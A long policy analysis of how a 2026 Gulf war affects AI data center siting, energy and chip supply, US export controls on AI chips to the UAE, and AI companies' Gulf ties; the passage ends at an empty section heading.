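In the Carnegie model of data center economics by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100 MW site in the United States is worth about $10 billion over its life. Doubling the price of electricity for all twelve years would cost $441 million, while opening a year late would cost about $550 million. Expensive gas therefore hurts a site in Germany or South Korea, but the long wait for a grid connection there probably hurts it more.

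### Whether the shock reached chip making

The same LNG shortage could have done much more harm by stopping chip factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the three main makers of the memory those chips need, are in South Korea. A shortage that stopped these factories would delay data centers in Texas as much as in Abu Dhabi.

Higher electricity prices seem unlikely to make TSMC unprofitable, because a chip factory earns so much from each unit of electricity. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, about 8 percent of Taiwan's consumption, and paid roughly $3 billion for it, about 3 percent of its revenue. It keeps more than half of its revenue as operating profit, so it would still make money if its power bill rose tenfold, to 30 percent of revenue.

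European gas prices have risen from about 70 percent above their pre-war level at the time of You's April analysis to more than twice that level now. TSMC still has a very large cushion against higher energy prices. Rationing would be a worse threat, since a factory can't buy power that isn't available. You expected Taiwan and South Korea to cut off other businesses before chipmakers, and Taiwan's government said that a major LNG producer had promised to meet its needs.

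Helium was the other worry, because chipmakers use it to cool silicon wafers and to keep air away from them. Qatar produces around a third of the world's helium as a by-product of natural gas, according to Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry*. Both the damage at Ras Laffan and the closure of Hormuz therefore cut the supply. The Indian think tank Takshashila Institution's *Impact Of The West Asian War On AI Development and Diffusion* (2026) named bromine as another threatened input, and Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) warned in April of a squeeze on chipmakers' supplies.

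Chipmakers could still get enough helium if a third of the world's supply disappeared, as long as someone could ship it to them. By one estimate, semiconductors take 24 percent of the world's supply, so chipmakers would need about 36 percent of what was left. They could outbid users such as makers of party balloons, and perhaps some hospitals with MRI machines. South Korea said in the spring that its reserves would last through June, and its two memory makers were looking for more in the United States, which produces about a third of the world's helium.

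Output of AI chips did not fall. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in late October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second. The computing power of its quarterly shipments doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. An advanced chip spends three or four months in the factory before packaging, so most of the third-quarter chips probably entered production after the war began. Sales might have grown even faster without the war, but these figures show no sign of a supply crisis.

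### Why American gas stays cheap

Exporters have to cool gas to a liquid to ship it from the United States to Europe, and the United States has a limited number of plants that do this. When those plants are full, European buyers can't get more American gas even if they offer ten times the American price. The extra money goes to whoever already owns the cargo or the right to use a plant, while the gas that can't be exported keeps American prices low.

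The link tightens as companies build more LNG export plants. On November 14, US plants took in a record 21.8 billion cubic feet of gas, more than 12 percent above a year earlier (Marcellus Drilling News, *US LNG Feedgas Hits New All-Time High of 21.8 Bcf on Saturday*, 2026). That is about a fifth of American gas production. On December 1, the Department of Energy authorized the Corpus Christi plant in Texas to export 15.45 percent more (US Department of Energy, *Energy Department Approves Additional LNG Exports from Corpus Christi LNG*, 2026).

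Qatar is one of the new customers. In October, QatarEnergy signed deals to buy up to 4 million tonnes of LNG a year from the American exporter Cheniere, to replace some of the output lost from its damaged plants. LNG Shipping Stocks reports that QatarEnergy was also discussing buying up to 3 million tonnes a year from Woodside, an Australian company building a plant in Louisiana, and at least 3 million from Venture Global, another American exporter. QatarEnergy already owned 70 percent of Golden Pass, a Texas plant designed to export up to 18 million tonnes a year.

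Ten million tonnes of LNG a year would take about 1.3 billion cubic feet of gas a day, or 6 percent of November's record. If it comes from plants already running at capacity, Qatar replaces another buyer and the American price doesn't change. But lenders want to see 20-year purchase commitments, so Qatar's contracts could help companies pay for new plants and tie American gas a little more closely to the world market.

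The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects the American gas price to approach $5 by 2035, adjusted for inflation, partly because of AI's demand for power (*Era of US$2-4/mmbtu Henry Hub natural gas prices ending*, 2026). Compared with this winter's forecast, $5 gas would add about 1.4 cents to the fuel cost of a kilowatt-hour, or about $127 million a year for a one-gigawatt campus running on gas. American fuel would still be far cheaper than Europe's is now.

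### How the rival sites compare

The Carnegie model ranks ten countries by the lifetime value of a 100 MW data center. Before the war, the UAE came first, with returns about 3.5 percent above those in the United States. Finland, Canada and India followed. The model's main input is the time from a project's approval to the day its chips start running. The UAE was two months faster than the United States, partly because its officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritize AI.

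Phillips-Robins and colleagues then tested two versions of the war:

- In a short war, construction in the UAE takes six months longer, the buildings and electrical systems cost 10 percent more, and insurance costs 0.5 percent of the investment each year. Returns fall to 1.7 percent below the American level.
- In a long war, the delay is a year, the extra cost is 20 percent and insurance costs 1 percent. The UAE drops to sixth place, 7.8 percent below the United States.

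They published these results in June and called them highly uncertain. The war is now in its tenth month and Hormuz is still largely shut, so the long-war scenario looks more accurate for a project starting today. It fits the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi poorly because G42 finished them with little visible delay.

The Gulf's energy advantage is also open to dispute. You cites Amelia Michael of the research group GovAI, who says that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States. If she is right, a developer who moves from Texas to Abu Dhabi saves less than three cents per kilowatt-hour, and possibly nothing.

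**The Nordic countries** are the best protected from the gas shock. Norway gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower, and Finland relies mostly on nuclear, wind and hydropower. In July 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, a 230 MW site near Narvik in the far north, where weak transmission links keep out most of the high prices farther south. The cold also reduces cooling costs. In the Carnegie model, cooling a 100 MW site over its lifetime costs $60 million more in a hot climate than in Finland. But cheap hydropower is limited, and governments may decide who gets it. In 2025 Norway's government planned a temporary ban on new cryptocurrency-mining centers to save electricity for other uses. Norway and Finland also have to consider Russian sabotage.

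**India** burns very little gas for electricity and gets about three-quarters of its power from coal, so the shock has affected its grid much less. It also has a huge number of users, which weakens the argument for serving them from the Gulf. In October 2025 Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. But building in India is slow. A typical transmission line between states takes 30 to 36 months, and land disputes often add years. The American company Colt started running a 100 MW data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second in the Carnegie ranking. It also has its own missile risk, since India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles and drones in May 2025.

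**Southeast Asia's** largest cluster is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Epoch AI's directory includes two sites there run by DayOne. Malaysia exports more LNG than it imports and has no hostile neighbor likely to bomb it. However, Washington may be slower to grant export licenses for sites in Malaysia than for sites in a treaty ally, because of possible chip smuggling to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling.

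**Japan and South Korea** are U.S. treaty allies, but they import nearly all their gas and are within range of North Korean and Chinese missiles. SoftBank planned a 150 MW data center in a former display factory near Osaka, and the South Korean conglomerate SK is building one of about 100 MW in Ulsan with AWS. Carnegie estimates that connecting a large site to the grid in South Korea takes 40 months, and one transmission line to the Seoul area is eight years behind schedule.

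| | Exposure to the LNG shock | Months to first operation | Documented project | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Very low | 24 | 10 GW campus in Ohio | Local opposition, grid queues |
| Nordic countries | Low | Roughly 24–36 (Finland) | 230 MW near Narvik, Norway | Limited hydropower, Russian sabotage |
| India | Low | Roughly 24–36 | Google's hub in Visakhapatnam | Slow grid and land disputes |
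| Malaysia | Fairly low | – | Two DayOne sites in Johor | Chip smuggling to China |
| Japan | High | – | 150 MW near Osaka | Imported fuel |
| South Korea | High | 40 | About 100 MW in Ulsan | Slow grid, imported fuel |
| UAE | Low, unless Iran hits the gas supply | 22 before the war, 28–34 in the war scenarios | 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi | Missiles and drones |

The American project is much larger than the others. The Nordic, Japanese and South Korean projects would each be useful for inference or for training smaller models, but none is close to one gigawatt, which Colossus 2 already exceeds. Few sites outside the United States are large enough for a frontier training run, and Abu Dhabi was supposed to become one of them.

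### American voters and a campus in Ohio

The United States has the fuel and the companies, but many of its towns don't want data centers. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in ten states on November 3, 2026, and voters backed restrictions in nearly all of them. OpenAI responded with a community compact, a set of promises to the places that host its sites. The compact can't lift restrictions that voters have already passed, though it may persuade towns that are still undecided.

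OpenAI's own projects had met opposition well before the vote. In an April review of the seven American Stargate sites, Epoch AI found that Lordstown, Ohio, had banned future data centers and that the Michigan site faced local resistance. OpenAI had also pulled out of a planned expansion in Abilene, so plans can shrink even after construction has started.

Four months later OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a far larger campus in Ohio, the same state as Lordstown. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a former uranium-processing site with at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure, twice the size of the whole Abu Dhabi plan. SB Energy, a developer owned by SoftBank, will build a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW of data center capacity and could reportedly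 pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI leaves and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss.

The lease and the ballots don't contradict each other, because residents of a suburb may see a data center as noise and a higher electricity bill, while people near a closed uranium plant may see 35,000 construction jobs. Giving a campus its own power plant also addresses the complaint that AI companies take electricity from everyone else, though its neighbors still have to live with the exhaust. Developers will probably put more of their compute into a few very large sites in places that want them, which raises the problem of concentration again.

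The Ohio campus won't relieve the shortage soon. Its first 800 MW should start running in 2028, and construction will continue through 2032. The remaining 800 MW of Stargate UAE is due at about the same time. An American company that chose Ohio over the UAE today would have safer compute, but wouldn't get it any sooner.

Equipment for such projects is scarce. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, is sold out through 2028. Developers can save a year or more by installing smaller turbines and engines next to their data centers, but these cost more to run and are hard to scale to a gigawatt. In 2024, new power plants waited a median of 30 months just for approval to connect to the public grid.

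If local votes and equipment shortages together delayed a typical American project by a year, the United States would fall from second to fifth in the pre-war Carnegie ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. That delay would cost an American site about 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, while the long-war scenario would cost a UAE site about 11 percent. If both happened, the United States would rank slightly ahead of the UAE but behind Finland, Canada and India.

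### What has actually moved

Many people predicted that the war would push compute out of the Gulf. In April the World Economic Forum (2026) published an argument that investment might shift to places that were safer and easier to insure. In Tom's Hardware's *The Middle East had everything data center builders and hyperscalers could wish*, Mayank Maheshwari of Morgan Stanley said hyperscalers "could divert projects from the Middle East towards Asia", naming Southeast Asia, Japan and Australia. Mark Whyte of the consultancy Control Risks said in the same article that he saw no slowdown in the Gulf and that "the volumes of work are only up". Neither man named a project that had moved, and Whyte's firm has a commercial interest in construction in a war zone because it sells security advice.

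Investors looked harder at Europe. A private equity manager told Semafor in March that interest in European data centers was greater than expected. Solaria, a Spanish company that connects data centers to its own solar power, was close to a record share price. But European companies linked to AI were already doing well on the stock market before the fighting, and investor interest doesn't mean the data centers will be built. The manager was also speaking less than three weeks into the war, before gas prices had made Europe a considerably more expensive option.

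G42 went to the United States for chips and power, not to escape the war. It has four times as much computing capacity there as at home, and Semafor had reported that figure by the 19th day of the war, too soon for G42 to have built that much in response. The October agreement in Greece is more likely to be a response to the war, but it is only an agreement to explore sites.

As evidence, the Ohio lease has the same problem. Washington and Tokyo announced the $33 billion power plant in mid-February, before the first strike, as part of a Japanese investment package. OpenAI signed the lease in August, when Iran's threat against Stargate UAE was still recent, with two of its Abu Dhabi partners, SoftBank and Nvidia, as counterparties. The war may have made OpenAI more eager to sign, but the campus would probably have found a tenant anyway.

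The hyperscalers have said little about their plans. AWS says it remains committed to Bahrain, and none of the large American companies seems to have announced that it is leaving the Gulf for a named site elsewhere. This is weak evidence that they are staying, since a company that had decided to put its next cluster in Texas would have no reason to offend Abu Dhabi by saying so. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a few such decisions could substantially change where it is built.

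The clearest effects of the war are within the Gulf, where Pure Data Centre Group decided to pause its investments and the UAE plans to spread out its later phases. Growth in the United States continues a trend that was visible well before February.

A real shift could also be too small to detect. Broadcom's shipments in a single quarter contained about as much computing power as the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE will have in 2028. If all the chips meant for Stargate UAE went to Ohio or Johor instead, the change would be hard to detect in a world total that grows by more than that every few months. You doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centers, even without a war, because it has only about 2 percent of the world's economy and a small workforce.

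The loss would be much larger for the Gulf states, and possibly for OpenAI, than for AI as a whole. It would also be hard to reverse, because a developer that has signed a 20-year lease in Ohio and ordered its transformers won't move that campus back to the Gulf after a peace agreement.

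## What the war changes for export controls on AI chips

No Gulf campus can run frontier models at scale without American chips, so Washington could slow construction there by blocking chip exports. Instead, it has made exporting them easier during the war. On July 10, 2026, two days after fighting resumed, the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement for the most important chip buyers in the UAE.

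### From the 2023 license requirement to the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, sorts countries into lettered groups. In late 2023 it began requiring licenses for advanced AI chips going to groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The rule covered the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar because they were in D:4, which BIS had created for countries that raise concerns about missile technology.

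The Bureau of Industry and Security also began requiring a license for any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever it operates. The bureau is still enforcing that requirement, according to its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

A license requirement still allows exports that the government approves. The Biden administration supported a 2024 partnership between Microsoft and G42, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

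In January 2025 BIS issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of the most advanced models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies such as Japan and the United Kingdom were exempt from the restrictions, while China, Russia and Iran faced extremely strict ones. About 150 countries in between, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, had import quotas.

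Cloud companies could avoid the quotas by getting BIS's approval and keeping most of their computing in trusted countries. An approved American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could place at most a quarter outside the trusted countries, with no more than 7 percent in any one of those other countries. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner mocked the 7 percent cap and the rule's exceptions as bureaucratic.

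Companies never had to comply with the rule. The main deadline was May 15, 2025 (JD Supra, 2025), and two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. But Commerce never formally repealed it. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still in the published regulations and that the announcement itself was subject to a law requiring agencies to submit new rules to Congress.

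The auditor can't make BIS enforce anything, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out. In July 2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

### Chips in return for alignment

Two days after abandoning the Diffusion Rule, Trump unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus with the UAE's president. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in exchange for access to Nvidia's chips and other advanced technology, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. It also agreed to align its security rules with American ones, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

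According to the think tank CEPA, David Sacks said that the investment would fund AI infrastructure in the United States "at least as large and powerful as that in UAE", and that American cloud companies would own and run most of the computing in the Emirates. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, matching the full 5 GW campus would require about $150 billion of construction in the United States.

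The UAE's promise about China is harder to value because the country had already cut all its AI ties with China in 2023, according to an International Institute for Strategic Studies report cited by DW. If that is right, the UAE mostly promised Washington that it would stick to an earlier decision, and the money was the new part of the bargain.

Washington planned to release the chips in stages. The agreement set a yearly limit of 500,000 processors, up from an earlier proposal of 100,000, and later licenses were to depend on how the UAE's investments went, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. In November 2025, Commerce allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If Commerce was counting individual GPUs, 35,000 would use about 70 MW, or about a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW.

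Commerce then considered a similar bargain for every large buyer. On February 26, two days before the war began, it submitted a draft rule for review. Under the draft, according to Reuters, Commerce might require foreign countries to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees before receiving 200,000 chips or more. Commerce withdrew the draft in March. A former official attributed the withdrawal to differing views within the administration.

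### The rule in force since July 2026

The current terms for the UAE are in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS moved the UAE out of D:4 and into A:5, a group made up mostly of close American allies, which makes it easier to send the country military equipment and other sensitive goods. For AI chips, BIS kept the license requirement but exempted a list of buyers:

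| Buyer | License needed for advanced AI chips? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies and government contractors |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No | Exemption expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives further notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No | No expiry date |
| MGX | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favorably |
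| Other companies in the UAE | Yes | May ask BIS to add them to the list |
| Companies in Saudi Arabia and Qatar | Yes | Both countries remain in D:4 |

Washington has put the UAE in the same country group as European countries, but has only partly matched their access to AI chips. A German company without a Chinese parent can generally buy the chips without a license, while an Emirati company can do so only if it is on BIS's list. The Wall Street Journal wrote in September that Washington had given the UAE the same access as European countries. Press coverage had made the rule sound broader than it was, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026).

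The change is large for the companies on the list. Just Security notes that BIS had imposed its security conditions through export licenses, so those conditions don't apply to chips that no longer need one. They include limits on remote access from China. The UAE is the only country in A:5 that doesn't belong to the international export control regimes, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Commerce was freeing G42 from licensing despite reported concerns about diversion to China.

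G42 and Core42 can keep their exemption beyond April 6, 2027 if they "become U.S. companies" by then. BIS hasn't defined the phrase, but Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. If the two companies miss the deadline, they will have to apply to stay on the list.

Most of the chips for Stargate UAE's next 800 MW will probably ship after the deadline, which falls well before that capacity is due. Oracle or OpenAI could still import them without a license, as long as every user was also on the list. It therefore matters a great deal whether G42 or its American tenants own the chips.

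Saudi Arabia and Qatar don't have these exemptions. The UAE is the first Arab country in A:5 (Ata, *Major US boost for UAE*, 2026). Saudi projects have continued despite the license requirement. In October, Humain expanded its deal with Nvidia by 84 MW, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). With GB300 racks, 84 MW would power about 43,000 GPUs. That is more than the 35,000 Commerce approved in 2025, so the project probably needs another license if it doesn't already have one.

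All these terms date from July. *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* (Combs, 2026) reports that Commerce finalized another AI export rule in mid-November. That rule may have changed some of the terms.

### Diversion, misuse and destruction

American officials designed the chip controls to prevent diversion and misuse. Diversion means that a buyer resells or smuggles the chips to China, and Lawfare describes it as a main target of the Diffusion Rule. Misuse means that the buyer keeps the chips but uses them for something Washington opposes, such as surveillance or work for a Chinese military company.

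Neither concern covers the risk that a third country destroys the chips. If the aim is only to keep chips away from China, destroying them also achieves it. When an Emirati company asks to join the exempt list, BIS considers American security and foreign policy interests, including the company's record of following export rules. A company could have an excellent record and still be building next to an air base that Iran has attacked.

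In its reasons for the July rule, BIS cited the war as an argument for sending more chips to the UAE. It praised the country for helping the United States in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign against Iran. That help may also have made the UAE a more attractive target, so Washington could be rewarding the UAE with chips for the same cooperation that puts the chips in danger.

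The rule has no conditions on air defense, the share of compute in the region or the location of the chips. No American official seems to have publicly proposed making licenses depend on the risk of an Iranian strike.

### What war adds to the old problems

Missing chips are the most direct link between war damage and chip diversion. With current Nvidia racks, a 100 MW building would hold about 51,000 GPUs. If the owner couldn't account for 2 percent of them after a fire, or about 1,000 chips, an inspector might not be able to tell which had burned and which had been diverted. A loss of that size would match the largest order of GB300s in the lowest tier of the draft rule that Commerce withdrew, according to Tom's Hardware.

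This risk is hypothetical, and AWS hasn't said how many chips it lost at its Gulf sites. Damaged hardware could also be worth stealing, because a processor can survive when the equipment around it is ruined.

**Inspections** also get harder. BIS had only 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios (2025). Its export control staff in the UAE might have to shelter or leave during an attack. At a July 2026 hearing, Kessler described his enforcement unit as overburdened, Legis1 reports, so help from Washington could be slow. Inspectors also have fewer license conditions to check for chips that arrived under the new exemption.

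The blockades of Hormuz have already **delayed deliveries** of hardware to the UAE, DW reported in June. Chips can come by air, but they can't run until the transformers and cooling equipment arrive by sea. Meanwhile they may sit in warehouses, where they are easier to steal than in a working data center, because there a missing chip would be noticed when a computing job failed. Delays also leave G42 less time to use its exemption before April.

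Staff withdrawals would weaken controls that depend on people to check customers' identities, watch for unusual use and keep records of the hardware. An American operator that sent its employees home could do some of this work remotely, but it would have to trust local contractors to guard and repair the machines.

An operator might also want to move its chips out of danger. G42 is exploring sites in Greece, which is in Country Group A:5, so it could generally send chips there without a license. Sending the same chips to Saudi Arabia or Qatar would require one, which makes it harder for Gulf states to back each other up, as Yasir Atalan proposes they do. BIS could approve emergency moves to particular sites in advance.

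The July rule allows buyers on the exempt list, which includes the Emirati armed forces, to transfer chips to one another within the UAE. In an emergency, G42 could therefore hand some of its chips to the military without a new chip license, although BIS's other restrictions on certain uses and users would still apply. If the chips stayed in the same building, Iran would have a stronger legal case for attacking it.

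### Pausing licenses

BIS could stop shipments quickly. It can suspend existing licenses, and it can remove companies from the exempt list by amending the July rule, which it issued without first asking for public comment. It can also send a company an "is-informed" letter to notify it that a particular export now needs a license. Kessler told Congress that these letters don't necessarily go through the same review by other departments as license applications, according to S&P Global. Representative Pramila Jayapal worried that this leads to ad hoc enforcement.

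A pause in chip shipments to the Gulf would limit how much Iran could destroy later, but it wouldn't protect anything already there. BIS would also struggle to decide when to end it. If BIS had paused shipments whenever the two sides were fighting in 2026, it would have stopped them in March, resumed in April, and stopped again in late June or July. The buildings take a year and a half to construct, so developers can't plan them around such a schedule.

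A pause would also be expensive for the buyer. A prewar Middle East Institute memo notes that AI chips have only a short peak before newer ones replace them, so regulatory delays can sharply reduce their return. By Carnegie's estimate, each month that the finished 200 MW in Abu Dhabi stood without chips would cost about $400 million in revenue. American AI companies would lose less if they could use the chips at home, but many U.S. sites are short of power.

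The diplomatic damage could be even greater. The UAE would lose chips because Iran had attacked it, partly for its ties to the United States. A pause might therefore be more useful as an emergency measure, lasting the few weeks needed to repair a campus's defenses or count its hardware, than as a policy for the whole war.

### Capping the share of compute in one region

The Diffusion Rule's 7 percent limit is the closest thing to a cap in US law. It is still in the regulations, but it applied only to companies that wanted approved status, and eight large American companies can now send chips to the UAE without that status. Besides enforcing the limit, BIS would have to add a cap to those companies' exemptions or revoke the exemptions.

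The 7 percent cap would be strict for a single country but loose for the Gulf as a whole. A company that wanted to fill all 1 GW of Stargate UAE by itself would need more than 14 GW worldwide, almost as much as the 15.7 GW at all 99 sites in Epoch AI's directory. But a company could put 7 percent of its computing power in each of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, leaving 21 percent within range of Iranian missiles, and still meet the 25 percent limit on computing outside the top tier. A cap meant for war risk would have to treat all the countries that one enemy can reach as a single region.

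BIS would also need to know how much computing power each company has worldwide, and companies keep that figure secret. It would have to decide whether chips that G42 owns and OpenAI rents count toward G42's total or OpenAI's. If they counted only toward the owner's total, an American company could stay under its cap by renting.

Even a well-designed cap would treat all chips alike, although losing a training cluster can set a company back much more than losing the same number of chips used for inference.

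### Requiring protection as a license condition

BIS can attach conditions to a license, as it did in November 2025 when it required security and reporting measures from G42 and Humain. Most of its experience is with conditions meant to prevent theft and misuse, such as the baseline security obligations that the Diffusion Rule set for approved data center operators. A requirement to protect against drones would be new, but it wouldn't need a new kind of license.

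The July rule greatly reduced the number of buyers for whom BIS can set conditions. BIS can still set them for Humain, MGX and any company in Qatar that wants advanced chips. It could also set them for G42 if the company has to apply for a new authorization in April 2027. That is probably Washington's best opportunity to tie the next 800 MW to better protection, since most of the chips won't have shipped by then. But conditions on G42 wouldn't cover any chips that Oracle or OpenAI imported under their own exemptions.

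The main weakness is that a data center operator doesn't control the country's air defenses. If BIS required a Patriot battery at every large campus, G42 would need Washington to sell the batteries and the Emirati armed forces to run them, while interceptors are scarce. The decision process isn't well suited to judging air defenses either. Under the July rule, the Commerce secretary decides on new exemptions within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Pentagon, which knows the most about air defenses, has no formal role.

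BIS could more usefully require safeguards that the operator controls and an inspector can check, such as the fire walls, separate power switches and off-site spare equipment that could have helped AWS. It could also require an up-to-date chip inventory, with a copy kept outside the region, and a plan for counting and securing the chips after an attack.

These measures wouldn't stop a drone, but they would reduce the damage and make it harder to hide a theft.

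### Chips that report their location

A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into the hardware and sends back. Signals travel through fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 200 kilometers away by cable. A chip on China's coast, about 6,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, would need at least 60 milliseconds to answer a server there. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed up the signal, so the chip can't appear closer to the server than it is.

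In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for exported AI chips. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that lets data center operators check their chips' location. The July rule for the UAE doesn't require location checks.

This method works best against ordinary smuggling and much less well in a war. When an attack cuts the power or the network, thousands of chips stop responding at once, and the server can't distinguish a chip that has burned from one that is waiting for electricity or being shipped to China. Many machines in AWS's damaged zones would have been unresponsive for months, and somebody would still have to go into the building to count them.

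Iran's proximity also makes it harder to locate chips in the Gulf by response time. Dubai is only about 150 kilometers from Iran, so a chip smuggled into Iran could respond about as fast as one elsewhere in the UAE. Using several servers around the Emirates could narrow down the location, but damaged cables and rerouted traffic would make their measurements less reliable.

A database of chip locations could also help an attacker choose targets if the UAE spreads the later phases of its campus across the country. And location checks wouldn't replace the limits on remote access that Washington gave up in July, because a Chinese customer can still rent a chip over the internet while it stays in its approved location.

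### Whether Gulf buyers could turn to China

China had few AI chips to spare in 2025, which weakens the usual objection that tighter controls would send Gulf buyers to Chinese suppliers. Just Security reported that Malaysia's announced deployment of Huawei chips, the first outside China, involved just 3,000 chips, each less advanced than Nvidia's latest. That was 0.6 percent of the 500,000 chips a year that Washington had discussed with the UAE. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC had reportedly made about 200,000 of one of Huawei's main AI chips, or 40 percent of that yearly figure. In September 2025, Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* concluded that only the United States could supply high-end chips at scale.

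Chinese production has probably grown since then, but Chinese companies still want American chips. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing license applications for certain chips going to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China from December 2025 through May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records don't show whether those chips were delivered, but Kessler's July hearing brought the first official confirmation that Nvidia's H200 chips had begun shipping to China.

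That is more than 12 times the 70,000 chips that Commerce approved for G42 and Humain together in November 2025, though many of the chips for China were probably older and less powerful. The approvals for China weaken the case for strict controls on the Gulf, because a Chinese company has less reason to smuggle a chip through Abu Dhabi if it can buy a similar one legally. It would still have a reason to smuggle the newest chips, which are going to Stargate UAE.

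The approvals could also strengthen the objection about Chinese chips over time. If Chinese companies run more of their work on American hardware, Huawei will have more of its own chips left to export.

Pausing chip exports for a few months would be unlikely to drive the UAE to Huawei, because a buyer in Abu Dhabi couldn't fill a gigawatt campus with Chinese chips on short notice. Refusing exports for years would be riskier, especially for inference, which can run on weaker chips in smaller groups. Conditions on fire walls, spare parts and inventories are much less likely to push buyers to Huawei, because meeting them would cost a Gulf buyer far less than giving up Nvidia.

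## How far AI companies and Gulf governments depend on each other

Gulf governments can't easily replace American chips, but American AI companies want things from the Gulf too. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published the day before the war began, lists compute, distribution and capital as requirements for meeting demand for AI. The Gulf can supply some of each: land and power for data centers, governments and oil companies that buy AI services, and sovereign wealth funds with money to invest. A company that needs one of these may not need the others, so OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft are in quite different positions.

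### What each company gets from the Gulf

| | Land and power | Money | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 GW planned at Stargate UAE, with no public lease | MGX joined its latest funding round in November 2026 | Abu Dhabi's government, its state oil company and Mubadala (November 2026) |
| Anthropic | No publicly known campus | Qatar Investment Authority joined a $13 billion round (September 2025), and MGX co-led a $30 billion round (February 2026) | Little public information |
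| xAI | At least 500 MW planned in Saudi Arabia with Humain (November 2025) | $3 billion from Humain (February 2026) | Plan to offer its Grok models across Saudi Arabia (November 2025) |
| Microsoft | 200 MW of extra capacity from Khazna (November 2025) | Hardly needs it, and put $1.5 billion into G42 (April 2024) | Cloud service for Abu Dhabi's government (March 2025) |

The entries for Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft come from announcements by the companies and their partners. Plans made before the war may have changed.

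xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, has substantial ties of all three kinds. The Saudi site would have about two-fifths of the power of Colossus 2, its largest data center, and Humain supplied 15 percent of a $20 billion funding round.

Microsoft said in November 2025 that it would spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and the end of 2029, including more than $10 billion on data centers and equipment. Its president, Brad Smith, stressed that the company was not raising this money there. The total is less than a fifth of what Microsoft planned to spend on AI data centers worldwide in a single year. Microsoft would therefore lose little by turning down a Gulf investor, but it has more of its own property within reach of the Emirati government and Iran.

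Anthropic has taken money from two Gulf funds across at least two funding rounds, and neither fund's share is public. It has no known campus that a Gulf government could shut down.

MGX holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and raised close to $50 billion this year, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also controls G42. Because MGX has invested in three rivals, it depends less on any one of them, and a company that refuses its terms risks the money going to a competitor.

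### OpenAI's deals in Abu Dhabi

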